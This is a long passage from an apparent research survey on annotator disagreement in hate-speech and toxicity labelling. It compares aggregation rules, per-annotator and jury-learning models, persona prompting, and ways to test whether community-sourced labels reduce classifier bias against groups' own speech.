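| Majority of in-group annotators | 1 of 3 says "toxic" | Not toxic |
| Share of all labels | 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 |
| Share weighted by population | 0.13 × 1/3 + 0.87 × 1 | 0.91 |

Every rule in the table involves a value judgement. A majority of all annotators gives each person the team hired an equal vote. Because the team hired three people from each group, it has also decided, perhaps unintentionally, that 13% of the population should have half the votes. An in-group majority gives the decision to the people the slur has been used against. It ignores the out-group and the in-group annotator who saw harm.

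The plain share preserves the disagreement but doesn't show who disagreed, since 0.67 could also mean that both groups split two to one. The weighted share gives every member of the public an equal claim, however little the joke affects them. The in-group has only 13% of the weight, so the score would still be as high as 0.87 if all three of its annotators had answered "not toxic".

A platform that uses a share must also choose a cut-off. If it removes posts that score above 0.5, the joke is removed under either share. If it is more worried about wrongful removals and sets the cut-off at 0.75, the joke stays up under the plain share but is removed under the weighted one. It is therefore best to store all six labels with each annotator's group, because the team can calculate any of the four results from that record but could not reconstruct it if only a result were kept.

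Storing the labels separately does not help if the classifier has no information about who gave them. Suppose the team enters the joke six times, once with each label, and trains an ordinary classifier that outputs a probability *p* of "toxic". Training reduces a measure of error, the loss, which for these six entries is usually −4 log *p* − 2 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *p* = 4/6, so the classifier learns only the share of "toxic" labels, and a cut-off of 0.5 turns that back into a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that training on separate labels still favours the opinions of the largest group. To keep the in-group's view available, a model has to learn which people give which labels.

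### A separate prediction for each annotator

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models that do this, traces the idea back to at least 2013. The version that later researchers often use for comparison comes from *Dealing with Disagreements*, which dates from 2021. It treats each annotator's labels as a separate task. A language model turns the post into a list of numbers, and each annotator has a small final layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training reduces the total

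loss = sum of ℓ(*y*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)) over every post *i* and every annotator *j* who labelled it

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave post *i*, *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction that annotator's head makes from the text, and ℓ measures the error. Annotators who skipped a post add nothing to the sum for that post. All the heads share one language model, so each benefits from posts its own annotator never saw. After training, the model predicts how every annotator would label a new post, and the user can combine the predictions by any rule.

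The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They compared the majority vote of the predicted labels with the real majority vote using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that the real majority had called hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flagged). The model with separate heads scored 59.5 out of 100, against 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority votes. Its precision was higher (59.0 against 49.5) but its recall was lower (60.0 against 68.8). Training a complete model for each annotator gave the lowest F1, 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

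It avoided the kind of false alarm that affects the greeting. The two classifiers disagreed on 1,945 posts, and in 58% of these cases the majority-trained classifier flagged a post that most annotators considered harmless. Most of these false alarms contained particular words, such as slurs or the names of social groups.

Disagreement between the heads also helped identify likely errors. The variance of the predicted labels, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model's majority vote was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A team could send posts with high variance to human moderators.

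The method needs a lot of labels from each person. The Gab annotators had given an average of about 4,800 each. On a second dataset, in which 82 people had labelled emotions, the separate heads beat the majority-trained classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers left out 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four, though most differences were small. Leaving out people who have labelled little is a poor option for a team that already has few in-group annotators. The tests also combined the heads' predictions by majority vote, so a predicted minority view would still be outvoted.

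### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let the user decide whose predicted labels count. They used the 107,620 comments mentioned earlier, which about 17,000 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Most had rated only about 20 comments, so the researchers borrowed a design from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film from their past ratings and those of similar viewers. Their model learns numerical descriptions of the text, each annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to, and combines them to predict a rating.

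The user specifies who should sit on a jury of twelve, for example four Black women and eight people of any background. The system draws real annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 randomly drawn juries and reports the median result, so that one unusual jury has little influence. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

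Suppose in-group jurors label the joke "toxic" one time in three and out-group jurors always do. A jury of twelve with *k* in-group members then gives an average of 12 − 2*k*/3 "toxic" votes. With six in-group jurors the average is eight votes, and it falls below half the jury only when at least ten jurors are in-group. A user who wants the joke to stay up would have to openly defend a jury with that makeup.

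The model's predictions of individual ratings on comments not used in training were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on combined labels and 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used only annotators' groups. More than two thirds of the improvement over the classifier therefore came from information about individuals. The average error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65, and fell from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

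The researchers also asked 18 moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, which was 74% White. The juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's in 13.6% of cases, mostly on comments that the real annotators had disagreed about more than usual. The moderators never reviewed these decisions, so the result does not show that they were better. Some of the differences may also not be due to who was on the juries, because the comparison changed both the classifier and the group of people it imitated.

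Filling jury seats by a single trait can be too crude. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images. Black raters agreed with one another 1.12 times as much as they agreed with others. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27 the ratio was 1.39, but among those aged 44 or over it was 1.06, which was not statistically significant. A seat described only as "Black juror" could therefore go to people with noticeably different views. Drawing many juries averages over these differences, but the user may not realise they exist.

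Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be misused. Someone could fill a jury with racists, or a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. The jurors also never talk to one another, so none of them can point out, for example, that a hateful-looking line is a song lyric.

### Predicting the targeted group's view

With a jury, someone has to work out which groups a post concerns. *When the Majority is Wrong*, from 2023, automates this with two linked models. One predicts which groups a text might harm. The other predicts how offensive a given annotator would find the text, using a short written description of their demographics, online habits and opinions about toxic content. The system then finds the annotators who belong to the targeted group and averages their predicted ratings. A platform could use the system to flag posts on which the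 group seems to disagree with the majority.

On the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, the system reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. The system depends on identifying the right group, though. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right targets for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. It was also much less accurate for some annotators than for others, with an average error for individual ratings of 0.69 overall but more than 1.24 for transgender annotators.

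The researchers hoped to reduce the number of intrusive questions annotators must answer. A model given only annotators' race, the social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem did as well as one given their full demographic profile. Any single answer helped little, as even the best, the opinion about toxic posts, only reduced the error to 0.87 from the 0.88 of a model that used the text alone.

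It is less certain that the model learned how groups differ. More than 91% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to one annotator, so the model could have recognised individual annotators by their answers and learned their habits.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are designed to learn more from people who have each labelled only a few texts. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture of experts, a model made up of several small networks called experts. For each prediction, a gate selects the two or three most suitable experts based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic traits, and passes this information to them. Experts can then specialise in the habits of different groups.

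They compared it with jury learning and other models on five datasets. On the toxicity comments, it had the lowest error for every demographic group, and it did nearly as well on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. Annotators disagreed a good deal on all three datasets and also on the DICES conversations, but in DICES demographic traits were only weakly related to the ratings, and a fine-tuned language model did better. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on the toxicity comments, the dataset it was designed for, which suggests that results in this field depend heavily on how a team sets up and tunes each model.

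Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, describe each annotator by a combination of traits such as education, politics, age and race. Training moves two annotators' descriptions closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. Traits associated with differences in labelling thus gain influence over the predictions. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for predicting individual annotators' labels. The last row is calculated from the number of labels of each kind.

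| Method | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on majority votes | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate head for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and traits, simply joined | 0.699 | 0.628 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin's model | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Answering "hateful" or "toxic" every time | 0.598 | 0.618 |

The increase from 0.415 to 0.725 is less impressive when compared with the last row. Flagging a lot raises F1 when many of the labels are positive, and the majority-trained classifier seems to have scored badly partly because it flagged too few items. The new model did learn something, since 73% of its "hateful" predictions were correct, compared with 43% for the program that always gives that answer. On toxicity, its F1 was only slightly higher than that program's.

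Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that detailed combinations of traits explain a good deal of disagreement, and that earlier work found little because it examined traits one at a time. Their test cannot establish this because they separated training and test data by text, not by person. Their counts imply that practically all the annotators in the hate speech test set, and about two thirds in the toxicity test set, had also supplied training labels. As with the 2023 system, a detailed combination of traits may have identified individual annotators whose labels were already in the training data.

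*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how far their labels agree, rather than by demographic group, and models the clusters. This suits a dataset in which people with similar views come from different backgrounds. However, a cluster has no name that an affected community would recognise, so it is harder for a team to say whose view it is using.

Annotator models may still work poorly for the people they are supposed to protect from being outvoted. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested several kinds of annotator model on what they describe as the largest collection of suitable datasets so far. The models generally made better predictions for annotators who tended to agree with others. Predictions were not significantly better for people who had given more labels, so asking dissenters to label more posts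 may not solve the problem. A team that uses an annotator model should therefore report its error for frequent dissenters as well as the average error.

### Annotators the model has never met

A model that could predict the labels of people nobody had recruited would save a great deal of money. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic traits make this possible. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 Americans, on offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model released in 2024, to predict individual labels. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographic traits (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both.

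When the test texts were new but the annotators were familiar, traits improved the predictions on all five tasks. Identification numbers improved them much more, and adding traits to the numbers did not help further. When the annotators were also new, neither traits nor numbers improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. An identification number cannot help predict the views of an annotator the model has never seen, but traits should have helped if the model had learned, say, how older women tend to judge swearing.

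To find out what the model had learned from the traits, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared a common one. Including traits greatly improved predictions for the first group but did not consistently improve them for the second. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her. This is why it matters that the profiles in the 2023 system were unique and that Zhang and Çöltekin's test used familiar annotators.

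On texts that divided people, a model given annotators' identification numbers came closer to the real spread of ratings than one given only the text, or the text and the annotators' traits. Learning from a person's own labels therefore works, but only for people who have supplied some. The study used four broad traits and an older model, so questions about beliefs or experiences of abuse might still help to predict the labels of people who have supplied none.

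### Persona prompting

Persona prompting requires no human labels. The team asks a language model to answer as a person with a stated background, such as "a Black woman aged 40 with a college degree", and records the answer as if that person had given it. A thousand answers cost very little, and the method can produce a label for any group the team can name.

Xu and colleagues tested personas with four models in 2025. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a lower average error than always guessing the dataset's mean rating on three of five tasks, but a higher one on politeness and doctors' communication. The other three models had higher errors than the same guess in all but one of their fifteen tests. The comparison slightly favours the guess, because it uses human ratings that the models had not seen. Adding labels from Llama's personas to real training data helped on offensiveness and conversational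 safety, but not on doctors' communication, which depends on personal experience of health care.

Studies from 2026 have found similar problems:

- Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested three models on datasets in which people had also marked the words behind their labels. Personas improved the classification of hate speech, but made the models' choice of words match people's less well. They did not resemble the real groups they were meant to represent, and they mostly agreed with one another. The models also called too much content harmful, whichever persona they used.
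- Mehrotra and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.2, found that results varied more with personas than with any other way of prompting, and that personas were often the worst option. In several cases, the range of plausible values calculated for a group never contained the group's real average.
- *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more traits to a prompt can reduce agreement with people, so a more detailed persona is not necessarily a more accurate one.
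- *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) tried to improve on simple personas by refining the prompts and combining their answers. Some personas remained less accurate than others under every method.

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 study, which divides a judgement into a baseline, a group effect and individual variation, had more favourable results, at least for averages. Some prompts only stated a person's background, while others also told the model to reason about how someone with that background might react to the text. Given only the background, the models nearly always predicted that the person would judge the text as everybody else did. When told to reason about it, they began to reproduce which groups were generally stricter or more lenient.

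They were much worse at recognising the texts on which a group departs from its usual tendency, and these texts matter most for reclaimed slurs. The best prompts beat chance by less than four percentage points. Predictions for individuals improved only slightly and inconsistently, because individual variation hides group effects.

The study also suggests that simulating individuals and averaging their answers is the wrong way to estimate what a crowd thinks. This method was off by 21 percentage points at best. When the models were prompted to reason explicitly and directly estimate the share of people who would find a text offensive, their estimates were off by an average of 17 points. For a text that divides opinion evenly, that is about the error a team would get by asking five or six people chosen at random. The 17-point figure slightly understates the models' accuracy, because one of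 the datasets has only about nine human labels per text to compare them with. But a team can reduce the error in a human survey by asking more people, whereas if a model misrepresents a group, asking it again will not correct the error.

### Speaking for a group and flattening it

The best-known objection to simulated participants is that a model may answer as outsiders imagine a group would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call this misportrayal. They point out that models learn from online text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text mentions "a blind person", the author may well be sighted.

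The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined members of another group would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' personas resembled more. When asked what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers as a non-binary person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons, and their answers as a person with impaired vision were in 18 of 24. GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, although the question had nothing to do with sight.

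These results come from models run in the summer of 2023, including GPT-4, and may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also found no misportrayal on labelling tasks such as judging toxicity, because changing the persona hardly changed the answers. Personas would therefore be of little use to a team that wanted the labels to vary, but the evidence for misportrayal applies more to open questions, such as asking a simulated community what a guideline should say, than to assigning labels.

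Flattening means that differences within a group disappear. If 80% of in-group annotators find the greeting harmless and a model always gives the most likely answer, a hundred simulated annotators will all find it harmless. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to the loss function used in training, which rewards likely text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real proportions, as in the six-label example. Later training probably contributes, since Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that models tuned for chat put most of their probability on a single answer. Wang and colleagues could reduce both problems but not remove them, for example by giving the persona a name common in the group instead of a group label, or by making the model's choice of words more random.

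Their argument about harm depends only partly on accuracy. They describe a long history of others speaking for disabled people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's wishes for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people. A model's answers could continue this practice even when they are right, because nobody would have asked the people concerned.

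### What simulation can be used for

A model can help a team plan its sample. If it predicts that in-group and out-group annotators will differ by about 20 points on posts with a certain slur, the earlier formula gives a sample of about 95 people per group. If the prediction is wrong, the team will have hired too many people or too few, but it will still have real labels. The team can also send in-group annotators first to the posts where the model predicts a gap, as *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests, along with a random selection of other posts in case the model has missed some. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept simulation for pilot studies, and in some cases where real participants would have to read distressing material or would cost too much.

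A model can also help estimate a group's average rating if members of that group check a sample of its ratings. Suppose a model's ratings imply that older readers would find 40% of a large collection of texts offensive. The team asks real older readers about a random 200 of the texts, and they find 46% offensive, while the model's figure for the same 200 is 38%. The team can add the eight-point difference to the overall figure and report 48%. Mehrotra and colleagues found that correcting a model with human ratings in this general way gave reliable ranges for every age group, including the over-fifties, for whom personas alone had failed. The team needs fewer human ratings with the model than without it, but still has to recruit some members of every group it reports on.

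Teams may be most tempted to simulate annotators when they cannot safely recruit them. *When the Majority is Wrong* notes that members of a persecuted group may be in danger if they identify themselves as annotators. A model's estimate of the group's views may then be better than leaving the group out, provided the team labels it as an estimate. However, no one can check the estimate against the group's real answers, and a mistake could do the most damage in this situation.

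A simulated annotator cannot consent on anyone's behalf, however accurate it becomes. Some communities refuse to take part in a project, and one writer turned down Tattle's benchmark because the pay was too low. A simulated annotator can also output a refusal, but the team can rerun the prompt until it gets a "yes", and nobody has the standing to object.

Annotator models also raise a problem of consent, because they imitate real people. Someone who rated 20 comments for a few dollars may become a juror on millions of posts without ever seeing the opinions the model predicts for them. Gordon and colleagues want annotators to know that others might work out private details, such as their sexual orientation, from the data. A team should also ask annotators for permission to model their judgements, tell them what the model will be used for and let them withdraw.

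Real people can also contest a decision. Gordon and colleagues propose that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let users try out alternatives, and they compare this to the right to challenge the exclusion of jurors in American courts. Such a challenge has to come from someone affected by the decision who can appeal, complain publicly or leave. Showing annotators a sample of the labels the model predicted for them would also help, since they can tell the team when the predictions misrepresent their views.

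A simulated panel is also unlikely to reveal a harm that the project has not foreseen, because an annotator model only predicts answers to the question it was trained on. By contrast, the contributors who suggested adding "profession" to the categories of Tattle's slur lexicon pointed out something that the existing labels could not express. A language model might well suggest that category if asked to criticise the scheme, and asking would take little effort. But it cannot describe an insult that started circulating in one school last week, or an experience that nobody has written down. A team that saves money on labelling through simulation could spend some of it on regular meetings with people from the affected community, and start each meeting by asking what the current categories miss.

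## Testing whether the new labels make the trained model less biased

A team that has changed its categories, annotators and aggregation rule still does not know whether its classifier is better. It would need separate evidence to show that its labels differ from those of an ordinary annotator pool, that a model trained on them behaves differently, and that the people affected are better off.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that resembles it |
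|---|---|---|
| The labels differ | Two pools disagree about the same posts more than two panels from one pool would | Two small panels disagree |
| The model behaves differently | Models trained on each set of labels, under equal conditions, make different mistakes on new posts | A model scores well against labels from its own annotators |
| People are better off | Users see less abuse or lose fewer harmless posts once the classifier is in use | Error rates fall on a test set |

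Any of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. In-group annotators may disagree with other annotators, but on too few posts to change what a classifier learns. A new classifier may score the greeting lower than the old one did, but still high enough for the platform to remove it.

### The labels in ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* trained a model on new labels. Its team took 2,520 statements about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written posts about minorities. GPT-4o wrote a hostile and a harmless Reddit-style conversation around each statement, and in-group annotators checked whether the conversations were realistic. The team kept 4,302 of the conversations, which brought the dataset to 6,822 posts.

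The 828 annotators lived in the United States. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it was about. This produced about 40,000 labels, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Out-group annotators had to guess how other people would react, so the two panels' disagreement on 27.5% of posts partly reflects how accurate those guesses were.

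The direction of the disagreement depended on which group the post was about. For posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, out-group panels more often saw harm that the in-group did not. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that the in-group reported. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding a conversation as context reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, so context does not reliably make up for a lack of in-group annotators.

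Some of the disagreement would have arisen even between two panels from the same group, as in the study by Goyal and colleagues. Agreement between annotators (alpha) averaged 0.36 across the eight groups, and 40% of posts counted as toxic. If all the annotators had come from one pool with that level of agreement, two panels of three would have disagreed on roughly 23% of the posts, according to a standard model of how opinion varies between posts.

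Chance alone would not push the disagreement in a consistent direction, and the team found statistically significant differences between in-group and out-group ratings. However, its test treated every rating as independent, although each annotator gave about 49. The same problem made POPQUORN's group differences look more certain than they were. The in-group panels were also unusual in some ways; for example, nine in ten of the Jewish annotators were men.

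### What the training comparison can support

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with downloadable weights, on 6,153 of the posts and tested it on the other 669. They repeated the training with three sets of labels, but always used the in-group labels as the correct answers in the test.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
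| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

The model trained on in-group labels classified two more of the 669 test posts correctly than the model trained on everybody's labels. This gap of 0.3 percentage points is no evidence of a difference, because the standard error of a single score is about 1.7 points.

The gap of 19 posts between in-group and out-group training is harder to judge. Both models labelled the same posts, so the gap depends only on the posts they labelled differently. If two equally good models differed on *d* posts, chance would typically produce a gap of about √*d*. A gap of 19 would be significant at the 5% level only if *d* were below about 94, or 14% of the test. The paper does not report *d*. It also gives only one score for each set of labels, and retraining the same model could shift that score slightly.

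The test also favours in-group training by design, because it counts in-group labels as correct. A model that perfectly reproduced the in-group panel's labels would score 100%, while one that perfectly reproduced the out-group panel's labels would score 72.5%. If out-group labels counted as correct, these scores would be reversed. The real out-group model scored 72.3%, so it matched in-group labels about as often as the out-group annotators did.

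If a team has already decided, for the reasons discussed earlier, that its labels should record the targeted group's view, it can still use the comparison to estimate what it would lose by training on outsiders' labels. The best estimate is about three percentage points, while training on outsiders' labels improved the untrained model by eight points. The comparison cannot help a team decide whose view its labels should record.

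Half of the combined labels came from the in-group, whereas in an ordinary crowd the in-group might have supplied a tenth or fewer. The near tie between in-group and combined labels therefore does not show that any mixed pool would work as well. The combined model also learned from six labels per post, while the in-group model reached about the same accuracy with three.

The same pool of annotators labelled the training and test posts, so the model could have learned those people's habits instead of views that the wider group shares, as happened with the annotator models described earlier. The dataset also contains up to three versions of each statement. The team reports no overlap between training and test posts, but does not say whether it kept all versions of a statement on the same side of the split. The trained model also did better than the original Llama on three other collections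 of posts, with an average F1 of 68.0 instead of 64.7. But the team tested only the in-group version on them, so the improvement may come from training on human labels in general.

### Mistakes that an accuracy score hides

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed threat and a deleted greeting. Testing whether a model is biased against a group's speech requires the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts the model flags. The false-negative rate is the share of toxic posts it misses.

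*ModelCitizens* does not give these rates, but they can be estimated from its accuracy and F1 scores. F1 equals 2*T* ÷ (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of toxic posts the model caught and *E* is its total number of errors. Accuracy gives *E*, and *E* and F1 together give *T*. The table assumes that 40% of the test posts are toxic, as in the whole dataset.

| Model | Accuracy | Toxic posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
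|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | about 87% | about 11% |
| Llama before training | 64.3% | about 18% | about 47% |
| Llama trained on in-group labels | 75.2% | about 21% | about 27% |

Perspective was less accurate than a program that always answers "not toxic", which would score about 60%. But it flagged fewer harmless posts than either version of Llama, because it flagged very little at the team's cut-off of 0.7. A lower cut-off would have caught more. Training on in-group labels greatly reduced Llama's false positives. The paper gives no F1 score for the version trained on out-group labels, so it is unclear whether in-group labels reduced them more than out-group labels did.

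Error rates can also vary widely from one collection of posts to another. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries in 2024. One of them, Perspective, flagged 1.2% of the harmless posts in ToxiGen and missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. On HateXplain, where the abuse is more open, it flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones. A team that tested the software on only one of these datasets would misjudge its error rates.

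Averages over a whole dataset hide failures on particular groups. In the same audit, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective flagged 87 posts about gay people correctly and 508 wrongly, including one that said "Gay people are awesome". About 85% of its flags were wrong, but that share depends partly on how many harmless posts the collection contains, so it is not a false-positive rate.

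A gap between groups may come from the choice of test sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, addressed this by using HateCheck, a test set that uses the same 421 templates for each of seven groups. They ran four language models on it in September 2026, and all four scored above 95% on a measure that gives hateful and harmless sentences equal weight.

One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates shared across groups, the model's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. The model was therefore reacting mainly to the slurs rather than to the mention of Black people. The effect is the same for someone whose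 greeting is removed, but the distinction helps the team decide what to fix.

The gap in missed hate speech remained under the same check. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their explanations, the models often described hostility towards women as a personal quarrel. A project that tests only for over-flagging would not detect this problem.

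### Training on feedback from different groups

Language models that write text also learn from people's judgements. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters who makes those judgements. They recruited 1,095 people, roughly half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some of its answers were very offensive.

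In the study, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For example, if 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. The researchers then trained seven small language models on feedback from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. Most of their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rated highly and less likely to produce those they rated poorly.

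GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table shows average differences across the seven models.

| Change in training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male feedback | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberal instead of conservative feedback | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black feedback | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
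| Five-point instead of two-point ratings | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of another method, GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower |

The differences between groups were small but statistically significant, so who gives the feedback does seem to change how a model behaves. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between female and male feedback. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote had more than twice the effect of the annotators' gender. A team that recruits annotators carefully could therefore lose more through a poor aggregation rule than it gained through recruitment.

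The comparison of aggregation rules is not quite fair, however. Each answer had about three ratings, so the version that kept them all had about three times as many ratings as the majority-vote version. With three people and five possible ratings, many votes also end in ties, which the researchers broke at random. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating (reductions of 0.158 and 0.146). Averaging the ratings also left one rating per answer but reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the amount of data cannot explain all the differences between the methods. The weakest method, with a reduction of 0.039, kept only answers on which all raters agreed, which would have left roughly 260 of the 1,761 answers.

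The choice of judge creates a bigger problem when comparing whose feedback is better. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on Black participants' feedback then received lower scores for emotional awareness from GPT-4o-mini. Their answers may have been worse, or GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more like the White participants did. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show which group's ratings it matches more closely. Finding out would have required Black participants to rate the trained models' answers.

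### A fairer comparison

A team should first separate the effects of the two remedies, since a community project often changes the definitions and the annotators together. The team can do this by training four classifiers.

| | Ordinary pool | Diverse pool |
|---|---|---|
| Existing definition | A | B |
| Definition written with the community | C | D |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of recruitment, and comparing A with C shows the effect of participatory design. Comparing D with B and C shows whether the two remedies work better together. If the team can train only two classifiers, it should compare A with D and not credit any improvement to either remedy alone.

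New definitions need this test because a model may not follow them as people would. Wang and Song gave their four models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not shrink significantly in any of them. The definition does not mention immigration status, and one model's excess of missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The explanation in its output was that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups". A community that accidentally leaves a group out of its definition could cause the same kind of harm.

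Each classifier should be trained on the same amount of data, because the comparison can otherwise be misleading. In *PersonaHate* (2026), which used artificial data, models trained on posts about a single group had an average F1 of 55.6%, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on posts about all 34 groups. The researchers credit the variety of groups, but the model trained on all of them learned from about 67,000 posts, probably many times more than any of the others.

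The comparison should give each pool the same amount of money rather than the same number of labels. In the earlier example, 30,000 labels from a pool that was half in-group cost about $5,800 before staff time. Without the screening for in-group annotators, the same money would buy about 42,000 labels. If a classifier trained on those 42,000 labels does as well as one trained on the diverse pool's 30,000, diverse recruitment was not worth its price as a way to reduce the model's bias.

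The team should also try changing the model while keeping the same labels, which is cheaper. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that three such changes failed to recover accuracy on contested posts and concludes that projects need better representation during annotation. Its experiments used only existing datasets, though, so they did not test whether new annotators would have recovered that accuracy.

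For the test set, the team should recruit community members who did not label any training data, preferably through a different organisation or website. The posts should come from real conversations and include ordinary posts without slurs. Several in-group and out-group annotators should label each post, so that the team can report errors against each group's labels. Readers could then see, for example, whether classifier D flags fewer greetings that the in-group finds harmless but misses more posts that outsiders find toxic.

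The main result should be the false-positive rate for each dialect and each target group. A classifier can lower this rate simply by flagging fewer posts, so the team should set each classifier's cut-off to catch the same share of toxic posts, say 80%, before comparing them. It should also train each classifier several times and report how much the results vary. Matched sentences like those in HateCheck can help explain any remaining gap.

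Detecting a reduction in bias requires more posts per group than most projects collect. Suppose classifier A flags 20% of harmless posts in African American English, classifier D flags 15%, and they disagree on 15% of the posts. A test would need about 470 harmless posts in the dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The *ModelCitizens* test had 66 to 107 posts per group, including toxic ones.

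Perspective API is no longer a good choice as the outside comparison, since it is about to close and Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. Its scores have also changed between versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will allow comparisons on old posts but not on new ones. A classifier with downloadable weights and a recorded version would be a safer baseline.

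### What happens to users

There is much less evidence about users than about labels. Neither *ModelCitizens* nor Ali and colleagues tested a deployed system, and many hate speech projects never build one. In *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, Wong (2024) reviewed 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020. Most of the developers had done nothing towards deployment except publish the training data, and only one team had created its systems with the groups targeted. The 2017 corpus is probably the source of the greeting's label, and the paper behind it had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents.

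Wong relied on public documents and older systems, so the review covers little of what platforms do privately or what newer community projects have achieved. It does suggest that good evidence is hard to find because university teams can publish a dataset on their own but need access to a platform to count wrongly deleted posts.

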